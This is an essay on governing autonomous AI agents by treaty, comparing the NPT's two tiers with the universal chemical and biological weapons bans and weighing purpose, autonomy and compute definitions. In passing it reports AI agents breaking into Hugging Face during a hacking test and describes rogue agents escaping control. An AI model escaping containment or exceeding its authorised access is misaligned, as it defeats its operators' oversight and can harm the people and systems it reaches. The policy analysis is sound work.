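# Universal bans on autonomous AI agents as an alternative to two-tier control

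## Universal bans, two-tier regimes and AI agents

A universal ban on autonomous AI agents would be a treaty that forbids every state, including those that enforce it, to build or run AI systems that pursue goals on their own. The main alternative is a two-tier regime, in which a few enforcing powers keep AI agents and no other state may have them. International law has working examples of both. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 leaves five states with nuclear weapons and denies them to all its other parties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ban biological and chemical weapons for every party, including the United States, Russia and China.

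In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and judged that nuclear models appear dominant in AI governance, especially in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would inherit its unequal treatment of states unless the drafters deliberately removed it. The chemical and biological weapons treaties offer a different starting point, though it is far from obvious that they suit AI.

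### Agents, rogue agents and enforcers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without a person approving each step. A programmer who asks a chatbot why her program crashes gets an answer and decides what to do with it. If she hands the same fault to a coding agent, she gets a repaired program. The agent opens the files, makes a guess at the cause, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass, and nobody signs off on the steps in between. One and the same underlying model can do both jobs, which makes trouble for anyone who has to write a legal definition. (The word itself can mislead here. In the weapons treaties an "agent" is a poison or a germ: Article I of the BWC, in the text that the National Academies Press reprints, covers "microbial or other biological agents".)

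A rogue agent is an AI agent acting outside the authority of whoever is responsible for it. It may have escaped, like the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. An agent is also rogue if someone deliberately releases it and then cannot or will not call it back.

An enforcer is a state or body charged with stopping others from running forbidden agents. No treaty gives anyone that job today. The nearest concrete case is "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe, summarised by Hatz, in which a group of states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits broadly, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay outside. Advanced chips are the obvious input to restrict. The member states would be the enforcers, and none of the three commitments would require them to give up the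 AI they help keep from others.

### Three designs

| | Two-tier regime | Universal ban | Universal renunciation with an international custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may hold the forbidden thing | The enforcers | Nobody | One international body |
| Duties of states | Different for each class | The same for all | The same for all |
| Precedent | NPT (1968) | BWC (1972), CWC (1993) | Proposals for atomic energy in the 1940s, none adopted |
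| Applied to AI agents | A few states run agents, partly to stop other people's | No state runs agents, and enforcement has to manage without them | States run none, and the custodian runs some on behalf of all |

The NPT divides states into two classes by the date of their first nuclear test. Article IX, as given in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. China first tested in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. India first tested in 1974, so it can never qualify under this definition.

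The two groups have different duties. Article I bars the five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II bars all the other parties from making or acquiring them. Article III requires only the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Any amendment needs the votes of all five, so no majority of the other parties can change the date on its own.

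No article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the five nuclear-weapon states a right to their weapons. The treaty just doesn't prohibit them from having the weapons, and Article VI adds a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Because a treaty can create two tiers by omission, someone judging a proposed ban on agents should check whether it leaves any party out of a duty, as well as whether it explicitly grants any party a privilege.

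A two-tier regime for AI may have a better excuse for inequality than the nuclear powers ever had. The NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons because they already had them, and IAEA inspectors don't need a nuclear weapon to inspect a reactor. The case for letting enforcers keep AI agents is partly practical, because they may need agents working at machine speed to find and stop other agents. If they don't need them, what remains of the case is mostly the wish to keep an advantage.

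The universal ban has two precedents. The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* counts 189 parties. Each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy or convert to peaceful use whatever it has, and not to help anyone else get them. The CWC opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It has 193 parties, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation. It is a much longer treaty, which explicitly forbids use, requires every party to destroy its stockpiles and weapons plants, and sets up a body with its own inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

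These duties applied to a great power in practice. The US Department of Defense announced on 7 July 2023 that it had finished destroying the American chemical stockpile. According to NTI, the OPCW later verified this and noted that all declared stockpiles in the world had now been destroyed. In a 1997 radio interview, Common Ground's *The End of Chemical Weapons*, the OPCW's chief spokesperson, Anil Wadhwa, confirmed that American chemical plants and military sites declared under the treaty would also be open to inspectors. The NPT places no comparable duty on the American nuclear arsenal.

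Under the third design, every state renounces the capability and an international custodian alone holds it. The idea dates from the first years of the atomic bomb, when the Baruch Plan and its forerunners proposed giving an international organisation a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived it for AI in 2024 but conceded, according to Hatz, that it has serious implications for sovereignty and lacks a modern precedent. Applied to AI agents, the design could still let a competent body run them against rogue ones without any state owning them. But the custodian would need a location, staff and a supply of chips. If one government came to dominate these, the result would be a two-tier regime that was international only in name.

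### What "non-discriminatory" means

Diplomats call a disarmament treaty non-discriminatory when it gives every party the same rights and duties. *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (2)*, a post on the blog The Trench, applies the term to the chemical and biological weapons conventions for this reason and contrasts them with the NPT. It also notes that each party to either convention has one vote.

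The word also appears in the NPT, which can confuse newcomers. Article V promises the non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions on a non-discriminatory basis, and Article IV recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy without discrimination. So a treaty can share benefits equally among its parties and still give them different rights to weapons. If an AI treaty promised everyone equal access to AI-designed medicines but let only three governments run agents, states that care about the word would notice that the treaty was non-discriminatory only in this weaker sense.

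Equal votes can work in different ways. BWC parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Article VIII* of the CWC gives each party one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's main organ, which decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if a 24-hour search for consensus fails. The Executive Council, which oversees the treaty between conferences, has 41 members, each with one vote and none with a veto or a permanent seat.

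Seats on the Council partly follow industrial weight. Each region fills its own quota and, as a rule, reserves some of those seats for the states with its largest chemical industries: five of ten for Western European and other states, four of nine for Asia, three of nine for Africa, three of seven for Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of five for Eastern Europe. That comes to 16 of the 41 seats. States with a big chemical industry therefore have a good chance of getting a seat, but they get no more votes than any other member. An AI treaty could reserve seats in the same way, based on data centres instead of chemical plants. This would be a small concession to powers that will want some recognition of their size.

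Non-discrimination rules out privileges and penalties based on a state's status, but the parties to a treaty can still penalize a state for its conduct. In April 2021, the parties to the CWC suspended Syria's right to vote and to stand for election to the Council because of its chemical weapons activity.

A universal ban also leaves some inequality outside the treaty's core duties. Under the BWC, states take suspected breaches to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT hold permanent seats and vetoes. In the chemical trade, members of the Australia Group coordinate their export controls on chemicals and equipment. NTI reports that some states complain the Group restricts trade with countries in good standing under the CWC. A universal ban on agents that left a similar group of chip exporters in place would meet the same complaint, and the countries outside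 the group would have more at stake.

India has made the case for equal treaties at greater length than most countries. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998), then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the five nuclear tests India had carried out that May. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they make the five recognised nuclear powers safer, and why deterrence should fail in South Asia if it works in the West. He would accept only universal, non-discriminatory disarmament or equal security for all. India declined to sign the NPT in 1968 but became an original party to both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions.

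Singh was justifying a bomb, and he dwells at least as long on China and Pakistan as on principle, so one can doubt how much the principle mattered. India's record on chemical weapons is harder to dismiss. It is one of the four countries that NTI lists as having declared chemical weapons stocks, so joining the CWC meant giving up an actual arsenal. India did this under a treaty that applies equally to all its members, though it would not forgo nuclear weapons under an unequal one. The comparison is imperfect, because a chemical arsenal is worth far less than a nuclear one to a country with nuclear-armed neighbours. India has also continued to support the CWC. In the same Common Ground broadcast, India's ambassador Prabhakar Menon, the chairman of the OPCW's Executive Council, praised the treaty as truly universal and non-discriminatory. India (2021) presented it as a model for eliminating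 a whole category of weapons, and India (2025) was still pressing for its non-discriminatory implementation.

In 2006, a commentator in The Japan Times listed equality, along with universality and the promise of effectiveness, among the reasons for the CWC's near-total membership. This explanation is shaky, since the NPT has about 190 parties despite its two classes. Comparing the states that stayed out is more informative. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. The CWC's holdouts include Egypt, which has not signed it, and Israel, which has not ratified it, but every great power is a party. For a ban on AI agents, the membership of the few states best able to run them matters far more than the total number of members.

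In the Geneva talks between states on autonomous weapons, "two-tier approach" has a different meaning: banning some weapons outright, typically those that no one could use in accordance with the laws of war, and regulating the rest. Unlike the NPT, which sets different rules for different groups of states, a treaty of this kind would apply the same rules to every party and would count as non-discriminatory. A delegate's support for a "two-tier approach" in Geneva therefore does not imply support for letting great powers keep what others must give up.

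### A ban on something in daily use

By late 2026 AI agents are ordinary business software, at least in large companies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. A ban would have to take agents away from these firms or exempt their uses. The negotiators of the 1925 Geneva Protocol faced a similar difficulty. According to The Trench, they could not prohibit the transfer of chemical weapons because industry and commerce widely used some of the substances that armies had fired in the First World War. They settled for banning use in war, and states did not open a treaty banning possession until 1993.

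Whether a universal ban could replace two-tier control depends on whether the enforcers, in practice the United States and China, would give up their own agents, and on who could stop a rogue agent if nobody were allowed to run one. A government that believes only agents can stop agents has a reason to refuse the ban, or to sign it and secretly keep some agents. Neither question can be answered well until it is clear which systems the ban would forbid.

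## Defining the agent that the ban forbids

A ban on AI agents needs a definition that leads an inspector, a company lawyer and a judge to the same answer about the same system. The chemical and biological weapons treaties involved a similar problem, since many poisons and germs also have peaceful uses, and neither treaty solves it by listing forbidden substances.

### How the weapons treaties define their object

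Article II of the CWC defines chemical weapons as all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. The definition also covers munitions that release such chemicals and the equipment for using those munitions. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. The Convention permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

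Diplomats call this technique the general purpose criterion. Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* (2018) explains that prohibition is the default and the permitted purposes are the exceptions, so the definition covers even chlorine. Chlorine is a chemical weapon when a soldier releases it to kill people, but not when a waterworks keeps it to disinfect drinking water. The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose, so a government cannot justify holding tonnes of nerve agent by saying it is for testing gas masks.

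The CWC does list chemicals by name in three schedules, but it uses them to set how closely inspectors monitor each chemical (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons*, 1993, Article VI). Schedule 1 chemicals face special limits on production and systematic on-site inspection, while those in Schedules 2 and 3 face data monitoring and lighter checks. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model United Nations conference, Schedule 1 is for toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose that states have developed or used primarily as weapons.

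The difference between the definition and the lists mattered in March 2018, when someone tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. None of the more than one hundred related structures in the Novichok family was in any schedule at the time, but the agent still met the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon. Arms Control Law reports that Russia maintained that states have to declare only chemicals produced for warfare, a reading that makes the schedules central to the treaty. Article II gives this reading little support, but the episode is a fair warning that an accused state will try to use a list in its defence.

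Article I of the BWC uses a shorter formula. It forbids germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with the weapons and equipment for delivering them. The treaty has no schedules and, by UNODA's count, only 15 articles. The formula has stayed current because it automatically covers newly designed pathogens, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a freezer full of anthrax belongs to a vaccine programme or an arsenal.

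### The model and the software around it

A drafter has to decide what a definition of AI applies to before choosing one. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes how engineers give the model tools, such as web search or the ability to run programs, and connect its inputs and outputs with software called scaffolding.

The scaffold of a simple agent is a loop. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model returns a request, such as to run a set of tests. The program runs them, adds the results to the text and sends everything back, repeating this cycle until the model returns a message that the job is finished. A competent programmer can write such a loop in an afternoon without changing the model's parameters.

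A ban on training models and a ban on running agents therefore cover different things. A training ban stops new models, including many that nobody would ever use as agents, but it does not cover agents built from existing models. Some of those models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the trained parameters and anyone with enough chips can run them. A ban on running agents would cover all agents built from existing models, but it would leave states free to train and store increasingly capable models that a short program could turn into agents.

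The CWC's drafters faced a similar problem with binary weapons, whose components form the poison when they mix. They put precursors under the same purpose test as the finished poison, and called the precursor that does most to determine the poison's toxicity the "key component". The model is the key component of an AI agent, but it has everyday uses such as writing emails, while the key component of a nerve agent usually has little civilian use.

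### Definition by purpose

A clause modelled on Article II would forbid all AI agents except those intended for listed purposes, as long as their kind and number fit those purposes. It would cover designs nobody has thought of yet but would not affect most business software.

A purpose test suits chlorine better than agents, because chlorine stays in its cylinder until someone opens the valve, while an agent can depart from what its operator intended. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and any sensible list of permitted purposes would include testing. A purpose test covers a government that builds agents for attack but not an agent that escapes from a legitimate job, and for many people the risk of such an escape is the main reason to want a ban.

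The condition about types and quantities is also much weaker when applied to agents. A tonne of sarin is itself evidence of a prohibited purpose, but a thousand copies of a coding agent look the same whether they are repairing software or searching for weaknesses in another country's software. The difference may be one paragraph of instructions. Every government would also describe its agents as protective, and the exception for protective purposes needs its own rules.

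Aguirre suggests forbidding development that is dangerous in itself, such as self-replicating and evolving systems, systems designed to escape enclosure or to deceive, and systems that can improve themselves autonomously. This list would make a reasonable Schedule 1 for AI, so that part of the chemical model does carry over. Self-improvement would be the hardest entry to word because, as he notes, AI already contributes to its own improvement.

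### Definition by degree of autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort systems into five levels by how much of a program's course the model controls:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses a tool and the inputs for it.
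4. The model decides what to do next and whether to carry on (a "multi-step agent").
5. The model writes new code and executes it (a "fully autonomous agent").

They argue that nobody should develop fifth-level systems, because the risks to people grow as people give up control, and that systems under some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. A definition based on these levels directly describes what the ban is meant to prevent. An inspector with access to a program's code could determine its level without guessing at anyone's intentions.

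It is hard to decide where a ban should start. A ban that starts at the fifth level would miss the many AI agents at the fourth, some of which could be very dangerous. An agent limited to a fixed set of tools could operate the switches of a power grid without writing any code, if those switches were among its tools. If one of the tools is a command line, the agent can also write and run code, so the distinction between the two levels disappears. Conversely, an agent that writes code constantly can do little harm while it is confined to a sealed test environment.

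The definition of the fifth level is also inconsistent. In their table, Mitchell and colleagues describe a model that creates and executes new code, but in their introduction they refer to code "beyond predefined constraints". Under the introduction's narrower wording, a coding agent would be legal as long as it stayed inside its test environment, which nobody can guarantee in advance. They acknowledge that agency is a matter of degree and that researchers have not agreed on the levels. An operator could also hire someone to click "approve" every few seconds, which would lower the system's formal level without changing anything else.

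### Definition by autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre, a physics professor, sees the worst risks in systems that combine strong autonomy, strong generality and strong intelligence. Strong autonomy means that a system can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or that someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means that it can handle a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. Strong intelligence means that it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do this across a broad range of tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, performs at an expert level but is neither general nor autonomous.

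This definition is attractive mainly because it spares a great deal of useful AI. Aguirre, however, uses it to regulate systems rather than ban them. Under his scheme, a system with all three properties needs a national authority's approval before training and, before release, a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below a set level. His outright ban applies instead to systems that exceed 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use. A ban based on the three properties would therefore rely on them more heavily than Aguirre does.

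Words like "significant" and "easily" are probably too open to dispute to define what a ban forbids. Aguirre concedes that clear lines are difficult to draw, since no existing definition would let everyone agree on when artificial general intelligence has arrived. He also warns that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others.

The most problematic part of the definition is the phrase about systems that can easily be made autonomous. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for judging potential instead of conduct, since it measures a plant's production capacity by what it could make in a year. But a capable general model only has to be run in a loop to become an agent. In March 2025 Aguirre could list GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. Companies now sell chat assistants and agents that use the same model, and under his wording the assistant would also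 count as autonomous.

### Definition by training compute

The remaining option is to count computation, which AI engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications of numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) state their core prohibition in FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt development towards superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

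| Size of a training run | New model | Further training of a finished model ("post-training") |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The draft treats all training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. It also limits unmonitored clusters of chips to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. On favourable assumptions, such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with only unmonitored hardware would be slow. The strict limit is a little below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and a thousandth of Aguirre's limit.

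Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A numerical limit also avoids disputes over wording. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

The draft still takes the purpose of training into account. States must presume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence, so they do not have to prove intent. The draft's technical body may also authorise larger runs for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

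Even so, the limits do not ban agents. People could still run existing models, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 of these had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues do not restrict running models because doing so would be more invasive, and they accept that this works only if the world halts development before anyone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe in use. A treaty against agents could not rely on the same approach, because the agents it would forbid are already running, so it would also need a clause on running models.

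Counting training compute is also complicated when a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Aguirre's method adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the definition of a training run covers computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so it would not clearly include the computation an existing large model uses to produce training data for a new small one.

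### Whether the MIRI draft binds everyone equally

The prohibitions are universal. "Each Party", including the United States and China, must refrain from training above the limits and must stop others within its jurisdiction from doing so. But those two states have more power than the others over how the rules are administered. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each can veto the technical body's decisions, including new thresholds and special authorisations. Inspectors from both must approve every run above 10²² FLOP. A Brazilian laboratory would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments, while an American laboratory would need the consent of its own government and one other. China and the United States would at least restrain each other, which the NPT does not require of its five nuclear-weapon states.

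*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines the same prohibitions with a broader council. The council has 15 members with one vote each and decides most questions by majority. Five seats still belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's council reserves no seats for them.

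Scher and colleagues' draft agreement contains a less visible inequality, based on the date it enters into force. A government or company that holds a powerful unpublished model on that date may keep running it, but a latecomer may not train an equally powerful one. The NPT's cutoff date works in much the same way. To be universal, a ban would have to forbid everyone from running the old models as agents.

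### Four systems under four definitions

Four hypothetical systems show where the definitions go wrong. The first is a chat assistant that answers questions and has no tools. The second is a coding agent that works unsupervised on a company's software for eight hours, writing and running code. Both use the same expert-level general model, which took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train before the treaty entered into force.

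A ministry runs fifty network-defence agents that isolate infected machines and block traffic by choosing from a fixed set of commands. They too use an existing general model, which the ministry has adapted with less than 10²² FLOP of further training. Finally, a new forecasting model, trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, takes in data and returns probabilities for many kinds of events.

A ban on systems that pursue goals over many steps without approval should cover the coding agent and the defence agents but not the other two.

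| | Purpose (peaceful and protective uses allowed) | Autonomy (only agents that write and run code) | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Rightly spared | Rightly spared | Wrongly caught: a loop would make it an agent | Rightly spared, but only because the model is old |
| Coding agent, eight hours | Missed | Rightly caught | Rightly caught | Missed |
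| Network-defence agents | Missed | Missed: they write no code | Disputed: a narrow job, a general model | Missed |
| Forecasting model | Rightly spared | Rightly spared | Rightly spared: it cannot act | Wrongly caught |

The compute test does worst, because it doesn't measure agency. Adding Aguirre's cap on running speed would not fix this. He estimates that a model of GPT-4's class can produce text at the pace of human thought with as little as 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Fifty such agents together would use less than 1/6,000 of the speed his cap allows. He also estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 needed about 10²⁰ operations per second to solve puzzles at human speed, so the cap would restrict compute-intensive reasoning before it restricted agents.

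The autonomy test misclassifies only one of the four systems, and a drafter can correct this by moving the line down to multi-step agents. The ban would then cover a large share of the agents that companies now use, so it would need exceptions defined by purpose. The result would look a lot like the CWC, with a broad prohibition on multi-step agents, a short list of permitted purposes, and compute thresholds that inspectors would use, like the CWC's schedules, to decide where to look first. This seems the most promising of the available designs. It would still depend on finding a loop of code, which an operator can hide far more easily than a data centre.

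### Borderline disputes and ageing thresholds

A bad definition will cause constant disputes over borderline systems. Disputes about chlorine concern facts, such as who released it and why, but disputes about agents would often concern the meaning of words, such as whether a daily review counts as "significant" oversight or whether an assistant with a calendar tool has become an agent. Every software update could reopen them. Scher and colleagues admit that even the definition of AI in their draft may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. They also worry about making it too narrow, since a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to race ahead with some other technique. Before signing, rival delegations could test the text by separately classifying the same fifty real systems. Disagreement about ten of them would mean the text needs more work.

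Numerical limits fail less noticeably, because training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, the draft's limit for new models unless the technical body grants an exception, would take about 10²³ in two years. After a little over four years it would fall below 10²² and need no approval. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computation as about two years of efficiency gains. A model efficient enough to fall below a compute limit stays legal until someone lowers the limit, whereas a general purpose criterion bans a new poison as soon as someone makes it for a forbidden purpose.

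One remedy in the draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately, but the change needs the Executive Council's approval to last beyond thirty days. The other is to slow the progress itself. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article VIII would restrict research into distributed training, more efficient AI chips, their fabrication, and training methods that greatly raise ability or cut the computation required. This would extend the ban well beyond agents, to university research. Lowering the thresholds would also affect universities, since a well-funded university laboratory already owns about as much as a cluster of 16 H100s. If efficiency keeps improving, Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

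## Why the great powers gave up chemical and biological weapons

A ban on AI agents needs the consent of the great powers as well as a definition. Those powers took much longer to give up chemical weapons than biological ones. In November 1969, after a single review of both, President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones. The papers from that review are the best evidence of why the two were treated differently.

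### Nixon's choice in November 1969

The review began with a request from Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary. Laird also wanted officials to stop using "CBW", the abbreviation for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The wording mattered because the case for keeping chemical weapons also protected biological ones as long as officials treated the two as one subject.

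In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, summarised the review in a top-secret paper. They described biological weapons as cheap, and potent enough for a small amount to infect hundreds of square miles, but unreliable and hard to control. Their main objection was that such weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons. Germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They would also be too slow a response to a biological attack, because the United States would have to detect the attack, deliver its own germs and wait for people to fall ill. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility".

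Germs meant to sicken soldiers without killing them offered an advantage, in the staff's view, only in a first strike against a poor country that had no defences and could not escalate. Biological stocks also decayed, and replacing the wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons a year and cost $800,000. Every agency opposed keeping a full biological arsenal, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services).

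The staff accepted that a secret biological attack could kill a large part of the American population and that the attacker might never be identified. They could suggest little defense beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. The government was prepared to give up biological weapons without any assurance that it could detect cheating, because having its own would not have helped against a country that cheated.

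Nixon announced his decision on 25 November and asked for no Soviet concession in return. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced all biological methods of warfare, confined the American programme to defensive research and endorsed the aims of a British draft treaty, the forerunner of the BWC.

American scientists had made real progress with germ weapons by the time the United States gave them up, but their government had found no good use for them. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as it reached fruition after 25 years. The United States then destroyed its whole stockpile over about three years.

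### Why chemical weapons took two more decades

Under the same memorandum, the United States kept its chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did. Nerve agents act quickly enough to be useful on a battlefield. If Soviet troops used them in Europe, American soldiers would have to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing, and retaliating with chemical weapons would force Soviet troops to do the same. In 1969 the United States held about 30,000 tons of chemical agent, and officials generally agreed that the Soviet capability in Europe was greater.

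Nixon kept the chemical weapons, although the National Security Council staff also set out the case against retaining them. Nuclear weapons might be enough to deter a chemical attack, and a threat to use them might be more credible if the United States had no chemical option. The case for retention assumed a war in which both sides used chemical weapons and neither used nuclear weapons, and the staff noted that nobody had properly examined how likely this was.

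Negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty began in Geneva in 1980 (Arms Control Association, *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*), but they needed a breakthrough between the two superpowers in 1989 to move forward (Zanders and French, *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1999). On 25 September that year, President George H. W. Bush told the United Nations that he would cut the American chemical arsenal by 80% if the Soviet Union came down to the same level. The next day, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov said Moscow would eliminate any amount the two sides agreed on, "even 100%" (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

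The two governments exchanged data on their stockpiles in December 1989 and signed an agreement on 1 June 1990. A fact sheet from the White House (1990) gives its main terms:

- Both countries would stop producing chemical weapons once the agreement entered into force, without waiting for a global ban.
- Each would destroy at least half of its declared stock by the end of 1999 and come down to 5,000 tons of agent by 2002.
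- Inspectors would visit during and after destruction, and the two governments would exchange stockpile data every year.
- Under a global treaty, each would go down to 500 tons within eight years. A special conference would then consider whether enough states had joined to justify destroying the rest.

The 5,000-ton ceiling would have cut the stocks that the two countries later declared by about 82% for the United States and 87% for the Soviet Union. The accord never entered into force, but it still mattered because the two signatories held more than 95% of the tonnage in the Arms Control Association's table of declared stocks, which gives no figure for Iraq. They had agreed on the principle of equal ceilings and on-site inspection before asking other countries to accept a treaty.

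### Halabja and the Gulf War

In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons and killed thousands of civilians. Iraq had already used gas against Iranian troops. Governments that had thought of chemical warfare mainly as a problem between NATO and the Warsaw Pact now had to consider regional powers too.

On 7 March 1991, a week after the Gulf War ended, the White House (1991) cited Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons on his own citizens when it announced wider export controls. This is direct evidence that Halabja influenced American policy on denying weapons to others, but it does not show that Halabja persuaded the United States to give up its own.

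The war may have had more to do with that. Iraq had chemical weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition, which had warned of severe consequences. This fits the 1969 argument that other weapons could deter a chemical attack, although nobody can be sure why Saddam Hussein held back. The offer of an 80% cut and the 1990 accord both came before the war, so at most it helped move the United States from very deep cuts to zero.

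That last step came on 13 May 1991, when Bush promised in a statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) that the United States would give up chemical weapons for any purpose, "including retaliation", once the convention entered into force, and destroy its entire stock within ten years after that. He also dropped an earlier proposal to keep 2 percent of the stock until enough other states had joined.

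Nixon had kept chemical weapons for retaliation, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, still wanted them for that purpose. In *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, it urged Bush to withdraw his offer to destroy the whole stockpile and to keep a small arsenal, because it believed that only a credible threat of chemical retaliation would stop an aggressor. Bush did not take the advice, and in August 1992 *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Chemical Weapons Convention* committed the United States to signing the finished treaty as soon as it opened for signature.

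### The chemical industry and the Senate

The CWC opens private factories to international inspectors. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006) describes its monitoring of the private sector as deeper and broader than anything governments had considered before or have copied since. Chemical companies in the United States had enough influence to hinder the treaty, but their main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators and campaigned for ratification.

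The companies had good commercial reasons to support the treaty. They earned their income from plastics, pesticides, medicines and other lawful products, which the treaty let them keep making. They also stood to lose business if the United States stayed out. Parties to the CWC may not transfer chemicals on its first two schedules to countries outside the treaty, and must obtain an end-use certificate before exporting chemicals on the third to those countries. The ban on transferring chemicals on the second schedule, which includes some with commercial uses, took effect three years after the treaty entered into force.

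By early 1997 enough states had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention for it to enter into force on 29 April, with or without the United States. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. On 24 April, senators removed conditions that would have delayed American ratification until Russia, China and several hostile states had acted. They then approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds. China ratified the next day and Russia before the end of the year.

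The trade penalty worked on the United States partly because American companies sold so much abroad. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty, even though its members already had over 95% of the relevant chemical industry by 2006, according to the foreword to Thakur and Haru's book. Zanders and French argue that access to trade and technology may be the only reason for a country that faces few military threats to join, but that it is entirely irrelevant in some other situations. This suggests that trade pressure may not bring in a government that considers what is banned vital.

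### Comparing the three decisions

The five conditions that people usually credit for the two bans were not all present each time.

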